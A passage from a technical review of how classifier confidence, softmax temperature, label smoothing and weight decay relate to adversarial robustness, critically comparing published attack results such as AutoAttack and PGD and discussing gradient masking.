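where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the toy classifier's cat picture, with logits of 2, 1 and −1, the DLR loss is $-1/3$. At a temperature of 0.01 the logits become 200, 100 and −100, and the loss is still $-1/3$. The factor $1-p_y$ in the cross-entropy gradient, meanwhile, falls from 0.29 to about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the film-review classifier.

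AutoAttack combines this loss with three other approaches:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps, and halves the step size and returns to the best point so far when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted DLR loss aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB searches for the nearest boundary using differences between logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* includes a proof that rescaling the logits doesn't change its result.
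- Square Attack tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and uses no gradients.

In AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one network, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. Their results for four CIFAR-10 networks, by Mądry, Atzmon, Xiao, Pang and their colleagues, show why a single attack isn't enough. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal.

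| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

Three of the four attacks give nearly the same accuracy on Mądry's network, and the Square Attack is weaker. On Pang's network, the cross-entropy attack leaves 89.48% accuracy, but the other attacks show that the network has no robustness at this budget. Random search should not beat an attack that can use gradients, so gradient masking is likely when it does, as on the last three networks. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, because a network that withstands it could still fail against an attack designed for that network.

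### Why training at a different temperature is a different experiment

Dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ inside the training loss changes what the network learns. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, derive the gradients for the last layer. If $f(x)$ is the vector of features and $w_i$ holds the weights for class $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_y} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(p_y^\tau - 1\right) f(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{\tau}\, p_j^\tau f(x) \quad (j \ne y)$$

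where $p^\tau$ are the probabilities at temperature $\tau$. A higher temperature makes the updates smaller for the same probabilities. It also spreads them more evenly over the wrong classes. For the toy classifier's cat picture, the update for "dog" is 7.4 times as large as the one for "truck" at a temperature of 1, but only 1.2 times as large at a temperature of 10. The same weighting affects the updates to the features, so steepness and the decision boundary change along with confidence.

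Training at a high temperature also tends to raise confidence when the network is used, because experimenters usually set the temperature back to 1 after training. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns logits that give a low loss after division by 100, so without that division they are much larger than usual.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, changes a network's confidence directly. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature, and then runs the second network at temperature 1. Papernot and colleagues reported that this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5% on one of their networks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner introduced attacks that succeeded every time on networks with and without distillation. The distilled networks had very large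 logits, which had stopped the earlier attacks from finding useful gradients.

### The 2025 temperature experiments

Xuan and colleagues trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 without the distillation step and again set the temperature to 1 for testing. They attacked them with 20-step PGD and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), both with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a 50-layer residual network trained from scratch and a vision transformer that had already been trained on a larger dataset:

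| Training temperature | Residual: clean | Residual: PGD | Residual: CW | Transformer: clean | Transformer: PGD | Transformer: CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.17% | 0% | 16.03% | 98.33% | 0% | 26.26% |
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% | 98.29% | 0% | 31.69% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% | 98.06% | 89.07% | 31.89% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% | 98.23% | 97.10% | 38.21% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% | 98.07% | 97.87% | 38.26% |

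The CW results show that the PGD figures overstate these networks' robustness. The PGD figures would make them far more robust than any network adversarial training has produced at this budget. But at a temperature of 30, CW reduces the residual network's accuracy to 43.35%, so its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that. It is probably lower, because at a temperature of 1 the same CW attack left 19.19% accuracy, while PGD fooled the network on every image.

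Testing at a temperature of 1 probably weakens the attack's gradients, although Xuan and colleagues say it prevents this. If a typical margin is 5 after division by the training temperature, then without the division it is 50 for a training temperature of 10 and 150 for one of 30. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rival classes' probabilities round to zero at a margin between 50 and 150. This would explain why the residual network's accuracy under PGD jumps from 0.56% to 91.09%. Xuan and colleagues don't report confidence or count zero gradients, either of which would help to test this explanation.

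Their own explanation has two parts. First, they argue that when the network is confident, the gradient hardly contains the true class, so PGD doesn't move directly away from it. In exact arithmetic this is impossible, because the true class has weight $1-p_y$ in the gradient, equal to the combined weight of all the other classes. Second, they found that networks trained at higher temperatures place an image's features at more similar distances from all the wrong classes, up to some extreme temperatures. PGD then has no obvious class to move towards. This might well slow an untargeted attack, but an attacker can choose a class to target.

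They concede that their networks aren't robust to targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the class. They also treat the DLR loss and FAB as effectively targeted, and report no AutoAttack results. But robust accuracy covers every allowed change to the input, however the attacker finds it, so the result fails the checks for gradient masking.

In a smaller experiment, Xuan and colleagues added temperature to adversarial training. The loss was the sum of a clean term at temperature $\tau$ and an adversarial term at the normal temperature. Raising $\tau$ from 1 to 70 increased the residual network's accuracy under PGD from 42.63% to 49.16%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. The higher temperature also makes the clean term's gradients smaller, so adversarial points may simply have had more influence on training. They tested these networks only with PGD.

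### A gain that survived recalibration

Raina and colleagues also trained their film-review classifier at a temperature of 200 and calibrated it before each attack. Compared with the classifier trained at the normal temperature, both with rescaled gradients, accuracy under attack improved by about 3 to 14 percentage points:

| Test | Training temperature 1 | Training temperature 200 |
|---|---|---|
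| Clean | 88.56% | 87.55% |
| bae | 32.40% | 35.83% |
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 26.83% |
| pwws | 21.36% | 31.49% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 35.18% |

The gain is probably real, because calibration alone removed the false robustness of the other overconfident classifiers. But it is modest, since every attack still succeeds on more than half of the reviews.

Raina and colleagues suggest that training at a high temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart, which makes the label harder to change. Larger logits can't be the whole reason, because multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't move the decision boundary, and calibration largely removes the difference in scale. The training must also have made the logits change more slowly relative to their size, perhaps by changing the features. The experiment doesn't support the idea that confidence causes vulnerability, but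 it also doesn't show that confidence protects the classifier.

### Label smoothing and penalties on large logits

Label smoothing lowers confidence by changing the training targets. In standard training, the target probability for the true class is 1. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets become 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these targets, which happens at a logit margin of $\ln 91$, or about 4.5. A larger margin raises the loss, so training no longer keeps pushing confidence higher.

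In 2018, Kannan and colleagues introduced logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits. The penalty doesn't directly control an input's distance to the decision boundary, because that distance also depends on how steeply the logits change with the input. A network can also reduce the penalty just by shrinking its last layer's weights, which has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature.

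Shafahi and colleagues reported in 2019 that label smoothing or logit squeezing, combined with random noise on the training images, often gave more robustness than adversarial training. The noise makes it hard to tell how much of the robustness came from lower confidence, as Xuan and colleagues also point out.

Mosbach and colleagues had already found in 2018 that logit squeezing mostly made adversarial points harder for gradient attacks to find, without giving real robustness. Rounding is unlikely to be why the attacks failed, because the logits are small. But gradient attacks can also get stuck when the loss surface around an image is uneven, and then more steps, more restarts and better step sizes help.

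Softer labels combined with adversarial training have also given less robustness than claimed. Wang and Zhang altered both the images and the labels during training and reported 66.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with clean accuracy of 92.82%. Croce and Hein measured a similar 69.62% robust accuracy with the cross-entropy attack, but only 26.93% with AutoAttack. Training on attacked images could account for all of the remaining robustness.

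### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) note in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that multiplying all the weights of an $l$-layer ReLU network without bias terms by $\lambda$ multiplies its logits by $\lambda^l$. For example, shrinking the weights of such a network with four layers by 10% reduces its logits by 34%, about the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1.5.

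Rescaling the logits after training doesn't move the boundary. During training, the scale of the logits determines which images influence the network most. When the scale is large, the images nearest the boundary dominate the updates. When it is small, the loss is almost linear, so every image counts nearly equally. In a linear classifier, the weights then point roughly from the average image of one class to the average image of the other.

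Galloway and colleagues tested this on the same logistic regression problem as Goodfellow and colleagues, telling handwritten 3s from 7s, with the same FGSM budget of 0.25. They set one classifier's initial weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and initialized the others randomly.

| Training | Clean error | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' original | 1.6% | 99% |
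| Start from class averages, $\ell_2$ decay | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, strong $\ell_2$ decay | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, strong $\ell_1$ decay | about 4% | 43% |

The classifier became more robust because the direction of its weights changed. Gradient masking can't explain the improvements, because FGSM is the best possible $\ell_\infty$ attack on a linear classifier. Smaller logits can't explain them either, because shrinking all the weights and the bias by the same factor leaves every FGSM result unchanged. Weight decay presumably lowered the classifier's confidence too, though Galloway and colleagues give no confidence figures for this test. If so, confidence and vulnerability fell together because weight decay lowered both.

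The benefit was smaller for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. When added to label smoothing, weight decay usually raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 3 to 6 percentage points for $\ell_\infty$ budgets below 16/255, and by at most 6.8 points. Above 16/255, the network without weight decay did better, but its accuracy had already fallen to about 15%. Galloway and colleagues increased the budget until accuracy fell to chance, which guards against severe gradient masking, but they didn't use a scale-free loss or a gradient-free attack in this test.

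They don't report average confidence on ordinary test images. On synthetic images that they optimised from noise to look like each class, confidence was 32–63% without weight decay and 41–81% with it, so weight decay doesn't lower confidence on every kind of input.

Li, Fan and colleagues ran FGSM tests in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* and found that stronger weight decay was associated with lower confidence. They call the accuracy results inconclusive, so the effect on robustness is less clear.

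### Outputs that don't have to sum to one

Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one class's probability raises at least one other. Li, Fan and colleagues suspected that this makes networks too confident about attacked images. They replaced softmax with a separate sigmoid function for each class, which turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1 regardless of the other logits. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with a binary cross-entropy loss for each class.

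Confidence on attacked images fell, as expected. The sigmoid network kept more of its accuracy than the softmax network for FGSM budgets below 0.1, but did worse above 0.1, so lower confidence did not consistently go with greater robustness. The sigmoid outputs can also saturate and weaken the gradient, and a one-step attack is a poor way to rule this out.

Li, Fan and colleagues tested two output layers that have no adjustable linear weights and whose outputs need not sum to one. Networks with either layer kept more accuracy under strong FGSM attacks than ordinary networks did, and were less confident. The two designs differ mainly in one constant, which is fixed at 0.5 in the first and learned during training in the second. The second was slightly more accurate on attacked images but also much more confident. This suggests that high confidence alone does not make a network vulnerable, though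 stronger attacks might change which design is more accurate.

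## Comparisons between models and between inputs

Few experiments change confidence alone, so much of the evidence comes from comparing networks or images that already differ. Higher accuracy or confidence tends to accompany greater vulnerability across networks, but within a single network, confident predictions are usually harder to change with an attack.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017, with accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%. From 1,000 images, they excluded those a network misclassified and picked a random wrong class as the target for each of the others. They then searched for the smallest change that made the network predict the target, using repeated FGSM steps for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the CW attack for the $\ell_2$ norm. Both attacks almost always succeeded,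 so they measured robustness by the size of the change.

The more accurate networks generally needed smaller changes. For six of them, Su and colleagues fitted the $\ell_\infty$ distance with

$$d_\infty \approx 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy})$$

The formula gives a distance of 0.038 for AlexNet, which has 56.9% accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has 82.7%. Halving the error rate lowers the distance by about 0.02. The formula can't hold for networks much more accurate than these, because the distance reaches zero at 88% accuracy.

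All six networks are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network in the study is both more accurate and more robust. Robustness has to fall as accuracy rises among networks chosen this way, whatever the pattern in the full set. So the fit describes the shape of the trade-off among the best networks, but its downward slope isn't evidence that a trade-off exists.

Several of the other networks don't fit the trend. MobileNet-0.50-160 had only 59.1% accuracy but was one of the most vulnerable. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and mostly more accurate too. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size. They got similar results on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so the trend doesn't come from testing the networks on different images.

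Su and colleagues didn't compare the networks' confidence, but one of their results shows that logit margins are hard to compare between networks. The CW attack can require the target class's logit to exceed every other class's by a chosen margin. With a required margin of 40, the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, even though that network was easy to fool. They explain that the range of the logits differs between networks, so the same margin is harder to reach on some than on others.

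Zhang and colleagues cite this study in support of their uncertainty principle. They expect the trade-off to depend on architecture, so they also count the similarity within families as evidence. But almost any explanation of vulnerability would allow for differences between architectures, and Su and colleagues did not measure either term of the inequality.

### Are the classes too close together?

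A trade-off would be unavoidable if images from different classes were so similar that an attacker could turn one into the other within the budget. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this by finding each image's nearest neighbour from another class. The table gives the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distances they found:

| Dataset | From a test image to a training image | Between training images | Usual attack budget | Smaller distance divided by budget |
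|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, any two images from different classes are more than twice the attacker's budget apart, so an attacker can't move both to the same point.

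Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A cat picture is at distance 0 from the class of cats and at least $2r$ from every other class. A change of length less than $r$ alters each of these distances by less than $r$, so the picture stays nearer to the cats than to any other class. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be about 0.106, more than three times the largest change usually allowed in attacks.

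This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these datasets, but it doesn't show how to train such a classifier. The construction uses the distance to every possible image of a class, and a real classifier has only the training images. A test image of a cat could be 0.22 from the nearest training dog and 0.3 from the nearest training cat, so copying the label of the nearest training image would be wrong. Separation is also a fairly weak condition in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, since two CIFAR-10 photographs are at least 0.212 apart if any one of their 3,072 pixel values differs by that much. Unseen images could be closer together than those in the dataset, though Yang and colleagues argue that such cases must be rare because the test sets contained none.

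They then tested how close existing training methods come to this ideal. To measure steepness, they searched around each test image for the largest change in the network's outputs per unit of distance, and averaged the results. TRADES, in the last row, is similar to adversarial training but puts extra weight on keeping the outputs steady around each image.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Steepness |
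|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, strong setting | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.1 |

Less steep networks were mostly more robust, but steepness doesn't fully explain robustness. The network trained with a gradient penalty was only slightly steeper than the adversarially trained one, but had half its robust accuracy. This would be expected if an input's distance from the decision boundary depends on the margin as well as the steepness. The steepness figures also depend on the scale of the outputs, so they aren't fully comparable between networks.

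Yang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining trade-off to poor generalisation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% accuracy on attacked training images but only 43.51% on attacked test images. Dropout helped in some cases. On SVHN, it raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 54.37% to 62.41% and its clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%, but on CIFAR-10 it slightly lowered the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

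On MNIST, the trade-off can disappear. The larger of Yang and colleagues' two networks had 99.51% clean accuracy and 86.01% robust accuracy with standard training. With the strong setting of TRADES, these rose to 99.59% and 98.73%. The robust accuracies may be too high because the attack was again ten-step PGD, here with a budget of 0.1, but the clean accuracies show that training for robustness needn't reduce clean accuracy on an easy task.

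### Overconfidence in robust and standard networks

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared networks by confidence instead of accuracy. They took 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and trained a standard counterpart for each architecture. They defined overconfidence as a network's average confidence in its wrong predictions, so a network that is right 95% of the time can still be very overconfident if its confidence averages 0.9 on the other 5%.

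On clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the standard networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The robust networks were generally less confident in both cases, and consistently less overconfident. The difference was larger on images attacked with PGD, where the standard networks were on average more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones. The robust networks' confidence still helped distinguish right predictions from wrong ones on these images. The few ImageNet networks in the study were also less overconfident after adversarial training.

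Lower confidence doesn't always mean better calibration. On clean images, confidence separated right from wrong predictions about equally well in robust and non-robust networks. Grabinski and colleagues report a much lower expected calibration error for the robust CIFAR-10 networks, 0.19 against 0.67, but the 0.67 is hard to believe. If a network has 90% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.9, its calibration error can't exceed 0.2 under the usual definition. The overconfidence results don't depend on this figure.

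Two architectures had unusually low confidence with and without adversarial training. One normalises the features and the last layer's weights, and the other combines three pretrained networks. Neither was robust without adversarial training, so low confidence isn't enough to make a network robust. It isn't necessary either, since a robust network with learnable activation functions stayed highly confident in its correct predictions, even on attacked images. That network was much less confident in its wrong predictions.

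Matching the architectures makes this a better comparison than one between unrelated networks. But some of the robust networks were also trained on extra data, and none of the standard ones were, so the difference in confidence could come partly from the data.

Surprisingly, the standard networks matched or beat the accuracy of the robust ones under the Square Attack. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarial training overfits to the kind of attack it uses. The Square Attack's random search may also have been too weak to find errors that PGD found easily, in which case the result provides little evidence of where the boundaries are.

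### Confident and doubtful images in one network

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared images within standard networks. They trained one network each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with accuracies of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%. For every test image, they used the $\ell_2$ CW attack to estimate its distance to the decision boundary. They sorted the images by this distance and split them into ten equal groups.

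Average confidence and accuracy both rose with distance from the boundary. Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack. The images furthest from the boundary had a calibration error close to zero. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most vulnerable group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set reduced overfitting.

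Some of this pattern comes from misclassified images. These tend to be very close to the decision boundary, as Mickisch and colleagues found, so they lower the accuracy of the groups nearest to it. If the network is also less confident about them, they lower those groups' average confidence too. The averages therefore don't show how well confidence predicts distance among correctly classified images alone.

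Confidence is even less informative about training images. Qin and colleagues note that a network can easily overfit these images and reach close to 100% confidence on all of them, so they ranked them by boundary distance instead. They then trained new networks with a variant of label smoothing that gives softer labels to images that are easier to attack. This cut the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 0.025 to 0.006 with little change in accuracy. This result shows that a network can learn to be less confident about vulnerable images, but not that the images became less vulnerable.

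### When the logit margin predicts distance

The logit margin can still distinguish images whose confidence rounds to 1. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) asked whether the margin ranks images in the same order as their distance from the decision boundary. They call a network margin-consistent if the two orders always match. In such a network, one could use a single margin cutoff to identify exactly the images whose classification an attacker could change within a given perturbation budget, without running an attack.

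They tested 32 robust networks, mostly from RobustBench, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and estimated $\ell_\infty$ boundary distances with FAB. As a check, they compared the share of correctly classified images with boundary distances above 8/255 to the robust accuracy from AutoAttack. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

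They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of image pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.74 means the image with the larger margin is also further from the boundary in 87% of pairs.

| Networks | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order | False alarms |
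|---|---|---|---|
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 87% to 93% | 12% to 30% |
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 84% to 91% | 13% to 33% |
| Xu and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 72% | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 64% | 83% |

The last column uses a cutoff high enough to catch 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary. False alarms are the share of safer images that this cutoff flags. For most networks the margin is a useful warning, but for the last two the cutoff would flag nearly every image.

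The earlier first-order estimate, margin divided by steepness, suggests why the ranking usually works. If a network is about equally steep around every image, ordering the images by margin also orders them by distance. Ngnawé and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the layers before the last stretch distances by about the same factor everywhere, at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary.

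A limit on the margin's steepness doesn't guarantee that images with larger margins are farther from the boundary. If the margin never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, an image at distance 1 from the boundary could still have a margin of 0.8 while another at distance 2 had a margin of only 0.5.

Low robustness doesn't explain the two exceptions. Xu and colleagues' network had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 on CIFAR-10, and across all 32 networks the agreement between the rankings didn't depend on robust accuracy. Both exceptions came from training methods that directly target the distance to the boundary. Ding and colleagues try to increase this distance for individual images, and Xu and colleagues prioritise the images closest to the boundary. These methods may move the boundary around particular images without changing their margins to match, but two networks are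 too few to tell.

The features contained at least some of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network on the features of 5,000 training images to predict boundary distance. Using its predictions raised $\tau$ from 0.28 to 0.57 for Ding and colleagues' network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

These results cover only networks with some robustness, because in a standard network almost every image is within the usual perturbation budget of the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that the relationship might weaken with very long training. Once a network fits its training data perfectly, further training tends to draw the features of all images in a class towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Images at different distances from the boundary could then have nearly the same margin.

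### Crowded regions

In *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022) grouped images by how the network represents them. They define a decision region as the set of inputs that switch on the same neurons in the layer just before the logits, so a single class can be spread over thousands of regions.

The main measure is the number of regions that contain at least one training image, divided by the number of training images. In one comparison, two networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 had ratios of 0.99 and 0.007. In the first, nearly every training image was in its own region, while in the second, many images shared regions. The only difference in training was the batch size, which was 2,048 for the first and 128 for the second. The second network was more accurate under FGSM and PGD attacks.

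Park and colleagues found the same tendency in most settings across 947 networks, covering three architectures and three datasets. But many of these are the same network saved at different epochs. There were only 180 training runs, from five random seeds and four batch sizes for each combination of architecture and dataset, so the very small p-values they report for related trends probably overstate the evidence.

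They then looked at individual images in a 16-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, they found the region with the most training images. They sampled 10,000 images from these crowded regions and 10,000 from all the others. The images in the crowded regions kept their labels more often under 20-step PGD, and the network was more confident about them. Confidence here means the logit of the true class, not its softmax probability, so it also depends on the scale of the logits.

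Gradient masking could produce the same pattern, because the images in the crowded regions have larger true-class logits. Park and colleagues' standard networks kept 33% to 40% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255, while Yang and colleagues' standard network dropped to zero at almost the same budget with half as many steps. Park and colleagues counted zero gradients among the failed attacks and ran AutoAttack on the larger set of networks, but they used PGD to compare crowded and sparse regions.

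The same doubt applies to the training method they built on this finding, which pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class's most crowded region. It raised the 16-layer network's accuracy under PGD from 39.94% to 61.08% without using any attacked images. Adversarial training reached 58.18%. A gain that large without adversarial training should be tested with attacks that don't rely on the cross-entropy gradient.

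### How both trends can hold

Both trends can appear in the same network. Suppose a two-class network correctly classifies two images, A and B, at epochs 5 and 40. The confidences and boundary distances below are invented, and the other columns follow from them.

| Epoch | Image | Confidence | Logit margin | Average steepness on the way to the boundary | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
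| 5 | A | 0.80 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | B | 0.95 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 40 | A | 0.97 | 3.5 | 11.6 | 0.3 |
| 40 | B | 0.999 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 0.5 |

At each epoch, image B has higher confidence than image A and is further from the boundary. Its margin is about twice A's, but its steepness is only slightly higher. From epoch 5 to epoch 40, both images gain confidence because their margins grow about two and a half times, but their distance to the boundary halves because the steepness grows about fivefold.

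An attacker with a budget of 0.4 would fail on both images at epoch 5 and succeed only on A at epoch 40. Robust accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 50% as average confidence rises, and the model is more confident on the image that remains robust.

Kendall's $\tau$ between confidence and distance is 1 within each epoch but −0.33 when all four rows are pooled, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The same reversal can happen between networks. If epoch 5 were an adversarially trained network and epoch 40 a standard one, these numbers would fit two published findings. Grabinski and colleagues found lower confidence in robust networks, and Ngnawé and colleagues found a link between margin and distance within robust networks.

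Neither kind of correlation identifies a cause. Su and colleagues' networks differ in architecture, size, input resolution and training. Grabinski and colleagues match the architecture but not always the data. Yang and colleagues compare training methods on the same data, but each method can change accuracy, confidence and steepness together.

Comparing images within one network holds the weights fixed, but the images differ. A clear photograph of a typical ship may resemble thousands of training images, which could both give it a large margin and place it far from the decision boundary. Its confidence would then predict its robustness to attack well without causing it.
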